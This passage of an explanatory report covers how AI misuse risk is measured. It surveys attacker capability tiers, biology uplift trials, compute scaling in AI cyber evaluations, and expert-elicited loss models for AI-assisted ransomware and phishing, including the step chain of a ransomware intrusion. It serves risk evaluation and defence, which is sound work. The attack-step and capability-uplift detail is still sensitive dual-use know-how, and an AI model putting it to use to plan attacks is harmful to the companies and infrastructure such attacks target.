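| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million | Experienced professionals | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
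| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions | 100 | A year | $10 million | Experienced in hacking, spying and physical operations | Vast infrastructure and state support |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | Years ahead of publicly known methods | State infrastructure built over decades |

The levels describe operations rather than organisations. An experienced hacker who sends the same crude attack to thousands of strangers is running an OC1 operation. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 for a handful of top priorities. An operation's level therefore depends partly on motive. If a spy agency decides that one company's model is a top priority, it could move from OC4 to OC5 by reassigning existing staff and money.

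RAND used these attacker levels to work out which defences a developer would need. Experts judged how feasible 38 methods of stealing weights, from cracking passwords to armed break-ins, would be for attackers at each level, and RAND summarised their views as scores from 1 to 5. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each intended to stop most operations by attackers at the matching level. A defence against a method generally becomes necessary at the first level where the method scores above 1. A company worried about criminal syndicates would aim for SL3. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running models, to protect them from the most advanced state attackers.

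In scoring feasibility, experts had to consider both whether an attacker could use the method and whether they would be willing to, given its costs and risks. Each score refers to a single operation. A method with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts, so a developer that expects many attackers can't safely ignore a low score.

A single scale makes attackers easier to compare, but RAND acknowledges that it simplifies them. Each level includes the capacities of the levels below it, whereas real attackers may be strong in one respect and weak in another. Magic's student works alone, like an OC2 attacker, but has the time and money of an OC3 group. Insiders are also hard to place. RAND puts a disgruntled researcher in OC3 alongside a ten-person crime syndicate because defending against either takes a similar investment, even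 though some of the defences differ.

Google DeepMind has used the scale to separate people who might misuse a model from people who might steal it. In a passage that Zhang quotes, it reasons that the actors who would gain most from help with CBRN weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to pose as great a theft risk as an OC3 group. If so, these actors would mostly have to use the model through the developer's service, where the developer can still refuse their requests.

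An attacker's level can matter much less when the developer's staff make a mistake. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to a different target, the techniques and know-how behind AI models. The experts consulted judged several methods feasible even for OC1 attackers, including using exposed passwords, exploiting misconfigured systems and tricking staff. The paper attributes this mainly to the defender's human and process failures. The researchers combined the experts' yes-or-no ratings into a five-point scale, so a high score reflects agreement among the experts rather than a measured rate of success.

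### Separating the attacker's resources

Security teams already share a vocabulary for describing attackers. Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) is a standard language for exchanging information about cyber threats. It has twelve terms for types of threat actor, including "criminal" and "terrorist", and seven for roles, such as "malware-author" and "sponsor". Its sophistication scale has seven levels: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. STIX also has fields for an actor's goals and motivations.

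These labels help one team tell another whom it is dealing with. They are less useful to a developer that has to choose participants, equipment and a budget for a test. Zhang therefore proposes six separate attributes, each with four or five tiers:

| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | Prompts a model through existing interfaces | Runs and controls a model | Builds tools and workflows around models | Alters a model's weights | Achieves breakthroughs |
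| Prior domain knowledge (P) | No relevant knowledge | Knows concepts, can follow protocols | Some expertise, can plan an approach | Carries out and troubleshoots work alone | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity (C) | One person or a cluster of up to 4 | About 4–12, informal leader | 12–30, defined roles | 30–100, central command | 100 or more, lasting institution |
| Operational infrastructure (I) | Publicly available resources | Access to restricted resources | Own purpose-built resources | Large, sustained facilities | None defined |
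| Financial capacity (F) | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1 million–$10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon (T) | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | 1–6 months | Over 6 months |

Technical sophistication means skill with AI models, while domain knowledge means what the attacker already knows about biology, hacking or another relevant subject. An experienced virologist who has only used a chatbot would score high on domain knowledge and low on technical sophistication. Infrastructure covers what an attacker has now, and financial capacity covers what they could buy or hire.

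A complete profile takes one tier from each row, which allows 12,500 combinations. An evaluator who is unsure can give a range instead, such as T1–T3 for anyone with up to a month. Magic's student would be T4 for time and on the boundary between F3 and F4 for money. An evaluator would have to guess his equipment and his skill with AI models, because Magic's description doesn't cover them.

Zhang adapted most of the tiers from existing work. The sophistication scale follows STIX. He based the organisational tiers on a study of 254 cases from a terrorism database, and the knowledge tiers on research into how people acquire skills, including laboratory skills that they can't learn from written instructions alone. For money and time, he looked for data on what attackers had spent and how long they had taken.

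### The evidence for the money and time tiers

The main source for the money tiers is a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. Nearly all the plots cost $50,000 or less, which puts them in F1 or F2. The higher tiers are based on individual cases. In 2026 dollars, the September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 (F3), and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin (F5). Zhang estimated some other costs from police disclosures and similar material online.

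Past spending may be a poor guide to attacks that use AI, since a model could replace some of the experts an attacker would otherwise have to hire. Some of the figures also measure different things. One example for F4 is the ransomware group Conti, which spent about $6 million in a year on salaries, tools and services. That money paid for a whole criminal business, so an evaluator can't work out from it what one attack cost. Zhang warns that data on expensive operations are sparse and calls the top tier preliminary.

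For physical attacks, the time tiers draw on a study of terrorism cases in the United States between 1980 and 2016. Only 272 of its 1,360 cases had usable information about planning time. About a quarter of those plots took up to 20 days to plan, and another quarter took 286 days or more. Zhang says the middle half ran from 20 to about 95 days, but his quartiles imply a range of 21 to 285. An evaluator who relied on the shorter range would greatly underestimate how long typical plotters were willing to spend planning.

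For cyberattacks, the evidence is dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before someone detects them. The security company Mandiant reported a global median of 14 days for 2025. About 42% of intruders went undetected for a week or less, and about 12% for more than six months.

Zhang acknowledges that the two sources cover different phases of an attack. The terrorism data measure preparation, while dwell time starts only once the attacker is inside. Dwell time also depends on the victim. If companies installed better alarms, they would catch intruders sooner, and equally patient attackers would appear to belong in a lower tier. The tiers are still useful for stating how much time a test assumes, but they are weak evidence of how long attackers would be willing to spend.

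### From a profile to a test

One of Zhang's worked examples could describe the invoice ring. Five criminals who want money work under an informal leader, with moderate funds and little knowledge of their target. He codes the group as [S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2]. Each code affects how a developer should test whether a model would help them:

- **Technical sophistication, S3:** Testers should be able to connect the model to other tools and build automated workflows around it. They don't need to retrain it, which would be S4.
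- **Domain knowledge, P2:** Participants should understand the basic concepts but know little about the target. The test should measure whether the model speeds up their research and lets them use methods that would normally require more expertise. Evaluators can give hints on steps the criminals would already know, so that participants don't fail at those.
- **Organisation, C2:** A few people should work together over several linked sessions, because one person in a single sitting would probably achieve less than the group could.
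- **Infrastructure, I3:** Evaluators should supply the tools and servers that the group would already have, and state what they supplied.
- **Money, F3:** The test should allow for an attacker with between $50,000 and $1 million. Research by the UK AI Security Institute, which Zhang cites, found that models succeed at more cyber tasks when testers let them do more computation. A test that spends a few hundred dollars may therefore underestimate what the group could do.
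- **Time, T2:** The group has between a day and a week, including preparation. Participants may need extra time to learn an unfamiliar test environment, since real attackers would already know their own tools.

Zhang's other example is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, with access to a university laboratory, less than $1,000 and several months to spare. Zhang codes this attacker as [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4]. The researcher already knows the science, so a quiz on biological facts would reveal little about the model's usefulness. Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps people with real expertise to plan and organise the work. A policy that described both attackers as "moderately capable" would not explain why they need different tests.

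Zhang's descriptions don't always match his codes. He codes the criminals as S3 and I3 but describes them as having "intermediate" technical fluency and rented infrastructure, which fits S2 and I2 better by his own definitions. He codes the researcher as S2 but describes someone with little experience beyond consumer chatbots, which fits S1. These differences matter in a test because evaluators who treated the criminals as S2 might not let participants build automated workflows, and could then miss a model's ability to carry out much of an attack by itself. Zhang checked the taxonomy against a published set of criteria, but he doesn't report whether two analysts given the same description would choose the same codes.

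### Should a profile include motive?

The criminals in the first example want money, and the researcher acts from ideology, but none of the six codes records either motive. Zhang designed the taxonomy to cover the capacities that would help someone cause harm with AI, so it does not include motive.

Suppose a second group of five has the same profile as the invoice ring but wants to punish a government by shutting down a water supply. Each group makes ten attempts a year and succeeds in 5% of them. If a successful fraud costs $1 million and a successful shutdown costs $40 million, the fraudsters cause expected losses of $0.5 million a year and the saboteurs $20 million. The groups would also react differently to new defences, since faster reversals of suspicious payments would deter only the fraudsters.

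The difference affects which test tasks evaluators choose, before anyone calculates a loss. A model's performance on payment fraud reveals little about whether it could help someone interfere with water pumps. The knowledge code also depends on the target, since the same five people might be P2 for office software and P1 for industrial equipment. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), guidance from an industry body, recommends that developers state the "adversary intentions" they are considering, as well as attackers' skills and resources.

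There is still a good case for keeping motive out of the six codes. Headcount, equipment and spending usually leave more evidence than intentions do, although gaps in the terrorism data show that even these can be hard to determine. Capability tests also measure what people with particular resources can achieve using a model. Participants have to match the attackers' skills, tools, budget and time, but sharing the attackers' motives wouldn't make them more capable. Analysts can consider motive later, when they estimate how many such groups exist and how often they will attack. Motive would also fit poorly into a scale of ascending tiers, because motives such as greed and revenge can't be ranked as higher or lower.

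This argument works well for choosing participants, but evaluators still need to know what the attackers want to achieve to choose the tasks. The six codes also partly reflect motive. The time horizon measures how long someone keeps pursuing a harmful goal, and Zhang gives the criminals a short one because they want a quick payoff. If the same five people wanted revenge instead, they might keep trying for months, and their code would change from T2 to T4 even though they had gained no skill or money.

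A developer could deal with most of this by writing the motive and the target next to the profile, without scoring either. The invoice ring's entry would read "profit, company payments", and the other group's would read "disruption, water supply". Evaluators could then give each group its own tasks, and analysts could make separate estimates of its attempts and the harm it might do.

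## How the choice of test participants changes measured misuse risk

Once a developer has a profile of an attacker, it can recruit people who resemble that attacker and measure how much an AI model helps them. Researchers call this an uplift trial. Some participants work with the model and others without it, and the difference between their results is the uplift.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model would help the invoice ring. It recruits 100 people with a basic knowledge of computing, picks 50 at random to use the model, and gives everyone a week to get a doctored invoice past a copy of the company's assistant. If 10 people succeed without the model and 20 succeed with it, the model has doubled the success rate. The developer assigns people at random because those who choose to use AI may be better at the task anyway. The trial measures only efficacy uplift, not how many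 criminals would try.

The pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reserves the term "real uplift" for cases in which AI improves a beginner's practical skills enough to perform a complex technical task competently. Under this stricter definition, a model that improves a beginner's skills but leaves them short of competence has provided no real uplift.

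### Two biology trials with different results

Two trials published in February 2026 seem to disagree about whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put participants in a physical laboratory, where they worked on tasks that together model how someone would make a virus from its genetic sequence. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, set questions and coding problems that participants could complete at a computer. Their team came from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and the universities of Oxford and California, Berkeley. (This Zhang is not the one who proposed the six-part attacker profile.)

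| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' relevant laboratory experience | 57 biology novices: 10 from non-STEM backgrounds, 47 with STEM backgrounds and programming experience |
| Assignment to AI | Random | The 10 alternated between tasks; random for the 47 |
| Models | Leading 2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers | A similar range, with safeguards |
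| Time | 39 four-hour sessions | Up to 1.5 hours for most questions, up to 13 for the longest task |
| Main outcome | Completed the core sequence: 6.6% with internet only, 5.2% with AI | Accuracy: about 5% with internet only, over 17% with AI |
| Effect (95% interval) | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

In the laboratory trial, four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it. Because so few people succeeded, the interval is wide, ranging from AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

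The researchers had expected many more people to finish, and planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Subject experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, were also wrong, forecasting 12% and 27%. Models of cyberattacks that rely on expert estimates of uplift may be wrong too.

AI may still have helped with parts of the work. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, but that comparison excludes everyone who dropped out or missed too many sessions. In an analysis designed after the trial, the team pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62,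 so AI may have had no effect or even reduced the chance of success.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but their interval is for an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times. Only ten participants shared the 206 written and multiple-choice questions, so the result depends heavily on how those ten used AI.

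### Why both results can be right

The trials measured different things. Someone can learn the right answer to a question about an experiment and still lack the dexterity, judgement or patience to carry it out. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in text. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made errors in the genetic engineering task.

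A large improvement in knowledge may also have little effect on how many people complete the task if most people fail for other reasons. Suppose 80% of internet users can eventually work out a good plan, and AI raises this to 100%. If only 8% of people with a good plan can carry it out, completion rises from 6.4% to 8%. In a group of 77, that is about one extra success, which a trial would almost certainly miss. If the planning questions were so hard that only 5% of internet users could answer them, AI could help much more.

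Participants in both trials probably got less out of the models than they could have. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI scored 25% on one molecular biology test, while the best model working alone scored 49%. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Both trials therefore measured the model and the user together, so more practised users or newer models could produce different results.

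Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* that what evaluation results mean depends on design choices that are often implicit or poorly documented. In these trials, the choices include participants' skill, the resources they receive and the task they attempt. James Zhang's six proposed attributes would help evaluators specify participants' skill and resources.

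### Participants' skill

Neither team tested how AI's effect differs between novices and experts. Zhang and colleagues came closest, because they had expert scores for four of their tests. Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four. On a virology troubleshooting test, for example, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts scored 22%.

This comparison favours the novices in two ways. They had up to 90 minutes for each virology question, while the experts had only 15 to 30. The experts also worked without AI, and some might have scored much higher with it. In that case, AI would have helped both groups and the experts might still be ahead. The comparison didn't include experts using AI, so it can't show whether this is true.

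Hong and colleagues found no sign that people with more biology experience benefited more or less from AI. But they could check this for only one task, growing cells, because too few people completed the others. Their participants were also all beginners, so they compared people with almost no experience to people with slightly more.

The missing comparison matters because a ratio measured on novices doesn't apply to every attacker. In an earlier example, ten skilled attackers succeeded in 15% of their attempts on the invoice company, while forty copyists succeeded in 2.5% of theirs. Suppose AI triples the copyists' success rate to 7.5% but raises the skilled attackers' rate only to 20%.

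| Successful frauds per year | Without AI | With AI | Extra frauds by copyists | Extra frauds by skilled attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone makes 4 attempts | 10 | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Skilled attackers make 12, copyists make 2 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 6 |

A trial with only novices would correctly measure a threefold uplift for them. An analyst who applied that figure to everyone would predict 30 frauds in the first case and 60 in the second, far too many in both. In the second case, most of the extra frauds come from the skilled group, even though AI helps them much less in relative terms. Researchers could measure both effects by recruiting novices and experts, assigning AI at random within each group, and giving everyone the same task and deadline.

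A user's skill may matter less where a model can do the work itself. In the RAND evaluation *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents could begin to use specialised biological tools, which could lower the expertise a user needs. They recommend further tests of whether agents can also handle design work.

### Participants' resources

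Researchers have varied resources more directly in cyber tests, where they can run a model alone and change how much computation it may use. They measure this computation in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A low token budget can stop the model before it finishes the task.

In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports tests it ran with the security firm Irregular. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only when testers raised the token budget from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Older models gained less from the extra tokens, so a low budget can also understate how much newer models have improved.

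A later analysis, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expressed the difference in human working time. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that would take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that would take about 14 hours. Even the larger budget may be too small, since AISI expects performance on its simulated networks to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

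McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, suggest that high budgets show what well-resourced attackers could achieve, while low budgets are informative about attackers with less money. But in the institute's tests, a run with up to 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. An attacker with $1,000, the top of RAND's amateur level, could therefore pay for about 100 average runs. If a model succeeded in 5% of them, each success would cost about $200. A low test budget may thus reflect the evaluator's costs, which build up over many tasks and repeats, more than what an amateur could afford.

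Attackers face limits on repeated attempts besides money. A tester can reset the target after each failure, while a real company might notice the first attack and block the next one. The testers also told the models when an attempt had succeeded, and such feedback can make a large difference. On a set of very hard academic questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit further answers raised their scores by 25 percentage points if they learned whether each answer was right, but by 9 points if they did not. An attacker who breaks into a network usually knows it has worked, but the invoice ring might wait weeks to learn whether a clerk had caught its forgery.

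These experiments are good evidence about one resource, computation, because the researchers varied it while keeping the model and task the same. The experiments had no human participants, so they don't show how much an attacker would gain from a longer deadline, a larger team or better equipment. In the two biology trials, the researchers fixed most of these resources in advance. For example, each laboratory participant worked alone and received the same equipment and supplies.

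### The task chosen

In the laboratory trial, the measured uplift depends on what counts as success. The AI group did no better at completing the core sequence, but a higher proportion of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Completion would matter most to a developer worried that someone will finish a weapon, while one that expects attackers to keep trying for years might pay more attention to the intermediate steps, because a person who gets further may eventually finish.

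Small changes to a task may also remove the uplift. In the one test where Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from AI, they had given participants the key scientific paper. Participants with AI scored 53%, and those without it scored 58%. The researchers suspect that providing the paper removed much of the need for AI's help, because participants no longer had to search for it. This is plausible but unproven, since the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. To test it, they would need to give the paper to a random half of the participants.

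If a task is so easy that nearly everyone succeeds with the internet alone, AI has little room to help. If it is so hard that nearly everyone fails even with AI, the trial will miss improvements that fall short of success. The RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee et al., 2026) found that many existing biology test questions no longer help distinguish between models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult questions that may be more relevant to real risks.

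Tests without people again give the clearest evidence on the effect of the task. McFadyen and colleagues ran the same six models with the same general set-up on five kinds of task. Raising the budget tenfold on research-level mathematics added about 12 percentage points on average, although the gain varied widely between models. On a test of medical advice, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added almost nothing. The biology trials also covered several tasks, but these are harder to compare. Laboratory participants could choose which tasks to work on and had to pass some before starting others, and the two groups of novices in the computer-based trial did entirely different tasks.

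### Motivation and persistence

Neither biology trial included anyone who wanted to cause harm. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. But unlike a determined attacker, they could not study at home, ask a friend for help or continue after the eight weeks ended.

A real attacker would also face obstacles that the volunteers did not. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and the necessary materials, and nobody had to hide their work. The trial's completion rates could therefore be too low or too high for a real attacker. The measured uplift from AI could also be too low or too high, because AI might help more or less with obtaining materials in secret than it did with the lab work.

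Most of the people who answered written questions for Zhang and colleagues were hourly staff who got no reward for good performance. The researchers point out that this gave them little reason to cheat. It also gave them little reason to persist when a question was hard or a model refused to answer. About 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, but the listed prompts for their written reflections didn't ask directly about refusals.

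The earlier argument for leaving motive out of a capability profile depends on participants trying as hard as an attacker would. If extra effort doubled everyone's chance of success, with or without AI, the uplift ratio would stay the same and only the absolute risk would rise. But determined people might also learn to use the models better, which could raise the ratio, and the gap between novices with AI and models working alone suggests they have much room to improve. In the laboratory trial, participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells. This is weak evidence against that possibility, because participants chose how much to use the models and those who were struggling may have asked for more help.

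Researchers could partly test how motivation changes AI uplift without recruiting anyone dangerous. They could offer a random half of the participants a large bonus for success, and randomly assign AI access within each half. If AI made a bigger difference among those offered the bonus, analysts would have reason to raise their uplift estimate for determined attackers. The bonus would still be a poor substitute for ideology or revenge, and no ethical trial could reproduce the fear of arrest.

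## Quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

To estimate an expected loss, an analyst needs to know how many criminals there are and how often they attack, which uplift trials don't measure. Murray and colleagues, a team led by the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, estimated both in a December 2025 report. The report estimates all four factors of the basic formula for nine kinds of cyberattack, first without AI and then with it.

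### From a scenario to an expected loss

The team worked in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. The researchers combined types of attacker, target and attack, and kept combinations that were realistic, common in the past and likely to benefit from AI.
2. Build a model of each scenario. Each model contains the four factors and splits the attack into steps from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, such as breaking in and stealing data. The attacker has to complete every step to succeed.
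3. Set a baseline, which is the loss to expect if AI gave attackers no meaningful help. The researchers drew on crime statistics, court cases and security companies' reports, and an expert reviewed each model.
4. Choose benchmark indicators. A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks for AI models. The tasks a model can solve serve as evidence of how much it could help an attacker.
5. Estimate the uplift. Experts judge how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task.
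6. Combine the estimates. A simulation turns the experts' ranges for each factor into a range for the total loss.

| Attacker level | Attack | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing a smaller company and altering an invoice | Money |
| OC2 | Buying stolen logins, taking data and threatening to publish it | Money |
| OC2 | Phishing for logins to sell to other criminals | Money |
| OC3 | Flooding a bank or retailer with traffic | Disruption, sometimes a ransom |
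| OC3 | Ransomware against a small or medium-sized company | Money |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a large company | Money |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a regional power utility | Disruption in a future crisis |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a major power utility | Disruption in a future crisis |
| OC5 | Theft of missile and aircraft designs | Intelligence |

In the first scenario, which is close to the doctored invoice, an amateur gets into a company's email and changes the bank details on a real invoice so that the payment goes to him.

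For step 4, the team considered two dozen benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI to mark the answers. It kept Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The team ran its simulations for two levels of AI. The 2025 level reflects the best scores the team had found by October 2025, which were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. At the saturated level, an AI can reliably solve every task in both benchmarks.

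The team improvised a way to turn a benchmark score into a level. The best system on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which the team ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113, slightly more than the sum of the first fourteen ranks, so the team treated the system as able to solve the fourteen easiest tasks. The researchers call the procedure imperfect. It gives experts a simple question to answer, but the question is about a hypothetical AI that differs from the one tested.

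The experts gave four numbers for each factor: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and revised their estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper by much of the same team, explains that this procedure is meant to reduce overconfidence. It adds that the nuclear power industry also relies on experts where it can't link cause and effect directly.

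Collecting expert estimates is slow. A single scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, and only nine of the 43 people the team approached agreed to take part. These experts covered one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against a small or medium-sized company. To cover all nine scenarios, the team had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert then checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

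### How the simulation works

The team modeled each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows showing which depend on which. The arrows run from the benchmark level to the number of actors, the number of attempts, the damage and the probability of each step in the attack. If an analyst selects a higher benchmark level, the network uses the estimates that experts gave for a more capable AI.

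Each step's probability assumes that the attacker has completed the step before. The probability of the whole attack is therefore a simple product:

**P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …**

Multiplying the experts' best guesses would hide how unsure they were, so the team used Monte Carlo sampling. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values to get an annual loss. It repeats this 100,000 times, and the losses that come up more often are more likely, according to the experts. Each round uses a single expert's values because someone who expects AI to attract many new criminals may also expect it to make them more successful.

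### A ransomware scenario in full

The report's appendix details the baseline for one scenario. The attackers are gangs of about ten people with about $1 million (OC3). They break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through unpatched flaws in internet-facing software. They steal data, encrypt files, and demand money both to unlock the files and to keep the data private. The gangs rent their ransomware from larger criminal groups, which take around 20% of the ransom.

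The team estimated the number of actors at ten, with a range of 1 to 40. It assumed that about 700 gangs and individuals rent ransomware and that 200 of them are OC3 gangs. It then assumed that 40% of those 200 gangs attack companies of this size, 40% of that group use both forms of extortion, and 29% of the gangs using both get in through software flaws. This leaves about nine gangs, which the team rounded to ten. The last two percentages are shares of attacks, but the team used them as shares of gangs. If most gangs use several methods, more than ten of them sometimes attack in this way, and each does so less often.

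The researchers estimated that each actor makes 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500. They reached this figure by comparing three estimates. A gang of ten has enough staff for about 150 attempts. Past numbers of successful attacks suggest 350. If a gang needs roughly one ransom a month to stay motivated, it has to make about 400 attempts.

The second and third estimates assume that 10% of attempts succeed technically, but the finished model uses 6.4%. At that rate, the estimates would rise to about 550 and 625 attempts, both above the top of the team's range. A gang that makes 200 attempts would collect only about four ransoms a year, a third of what the argument from morale requires. Either the baseline number of attempts is too low or gangs can manage on less regular income than the team supposed.

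The **probability of success** is 6.4%, the product of the step probabilities in the table below. The right-hand column gives the simulated experts' most likely values at the saturated level. Steps with a baseline probability of at least 85% keep their baseline value because the team didn't ask for new estimates of them.

| Step | Without AI | Saturated AI |
|---|---|---|
| Break in | 60% | 77% |
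| Run malicious code | 50% | 60% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 82% |
| Explore the network | 85% | 85% |
| Move to other machines | 65% | 71% |
| Collect data | 90% | 90% |
| Stay in contact with the malware | 90% | 90% |
| Send the data out | 85% | 85% |
| Encrypt files | 80% | 84% |
| **All steps** | **6.4%** | **13.2%** |

**Damage per success: $815,000.** Recovery costs $650,000. The average ransom is $550,000, but only about 30% of victims pay, which adds $165,000.

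These four numbers give a baseline loss of about $104 million a year. (Murray and colleagues round the damage to $0.8 million and get $102 million.)

To see how much each factor could add, take the simulated experts' most likely values for saturated AI and change one factor at a time. This is illustrative arithmetic, not a result from the report:

| Case | Actors | Attempts each | Success | Damage | Expected annual loss |
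|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 200 | 6.4% | $815,000 | $104m |
| More actors | 18 | 200 | 6.4% | $815,000 | $188m |
| More attempts | 10 | 250 | 6.4% | $815,000 | $130m |
| Better success | 10 | 200 | 13.2% | $815,000 | $215m |
| More damage | 10 | 200 | 6.4% | $950,000 | $122m |
| All four | 18 | 250 | 13.2% | $950,000 | $564m |

No single factor much more than doubles the loss, but together they multiply it by about 5.4.

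The team's simulation gives different totals, because it uses the experts' whole ranges and not just their most likely values:

| AI level | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $9m | $103m | $1.7bn |
| Saturated | $30m | $196m | $2.9bn |

The most likely simulated loss for saturated AI is about a third of the $564 million calculated by simple arithmetic. Several steps have wide probability ranges, and a low draw for any one of them reduces the chance that the whole attack succeeds. The simulated probability of success is most often around 4.4%, while multiplying the most likely values for the individual steps gives 13.2%.

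When the team compared simulated averages, it found that 2025 AI increased the risk in this scenario. The simulated $103 million is close to the baseline of $104 million, but the two figures are not comparable because the first is the peak of a simulation and the second is a product of best guesses.

The ranges are also very wide. At the 2025 level, the 95th percentile is about 200 times the 5th, while moving from 2025 AI to saturated AI roughly doubles the most likely loss. A company could use the model to think about whether its risk is rising, but would learn little about how much insurance to buy.

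### Results across the nine scenarios

The simulated experts' estimates implied that 2025 AI raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The amateur phishing attack had the largest relative increase. The simulated experts argued that AI could already help a criminal research targets and write them personalized emails.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected loss fell. The team gives two reasons. The simulated experts thought AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. They also tended to give narrower, more even ranges than the baseline, which can lower an average even if nobody expects less crime.

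The second effect follows from the way the team turned ranges into averages. For quantities such as the number of actors, it used this formula:

**average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6**

Suppose the baseline has a minimum of 0, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 50, giving an average of 15. If a simulated expert also thinks 10 is most likely but gives a range of 5 to 15, the average drops to 10. The estimated risk falls by a third, even though the most likely value is the same. The same effect may have hidden some of the uplift in the other seven scenarios, so the count of seven out of nine is less reliable than it seems.

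The team found no consistent difference in how much AI helps low-level and high-level attackers. However, the scenarios also differ in target and method, so they are a poor test of this question. A better test would give an amateur and a state agency the same task, which is rarely possible.

To divide the increase among the four factors, the researchers used Shapley values, a method of sharing credit for a joint result. In a model that only multiplies, the method is simple. If AI doubles the number of actors and quadruples the chance of success, the loss rises eightfold, which is three doublings. The actors account for one of the three and success for two. In general, a factor's share is the logarithm of its own multiple divided by the sum of the logarithms for all the factors. (If a factor falls, its share is negative, and the sum ignores the minus signs.)

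For the illustrative ransomware figures, this method attributes 43% of the increase to success, 35% to the number of actors, 13% to attempts and 9% to damage. Across the team's nine simulated scenarios, the factor that mattered most in one could be insignificant or even negative in another. The number of attempts was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts explained that more attacks would increase the risk of arrest and require more servers and other infrastructure.

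The researchers also checked whether AI would let attackers move to bigger victims. For ransomware, they found no clear sign of this, since the number of gangs attacking smaller companies rose while the number attacking large ones barely changed. For power utilities, saturated AI drew more attackers towards large targets, but successful attacks on large utilities still increased less than those on small ones. The models estimate each size of victim separately, so a gang that moves to larger companies is still counted in the estimate for smaller ones.

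### Human and simulated experts

Human and simulated experts both made estimates only for the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the cost of recovery, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, and the human experts' estimated increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'.

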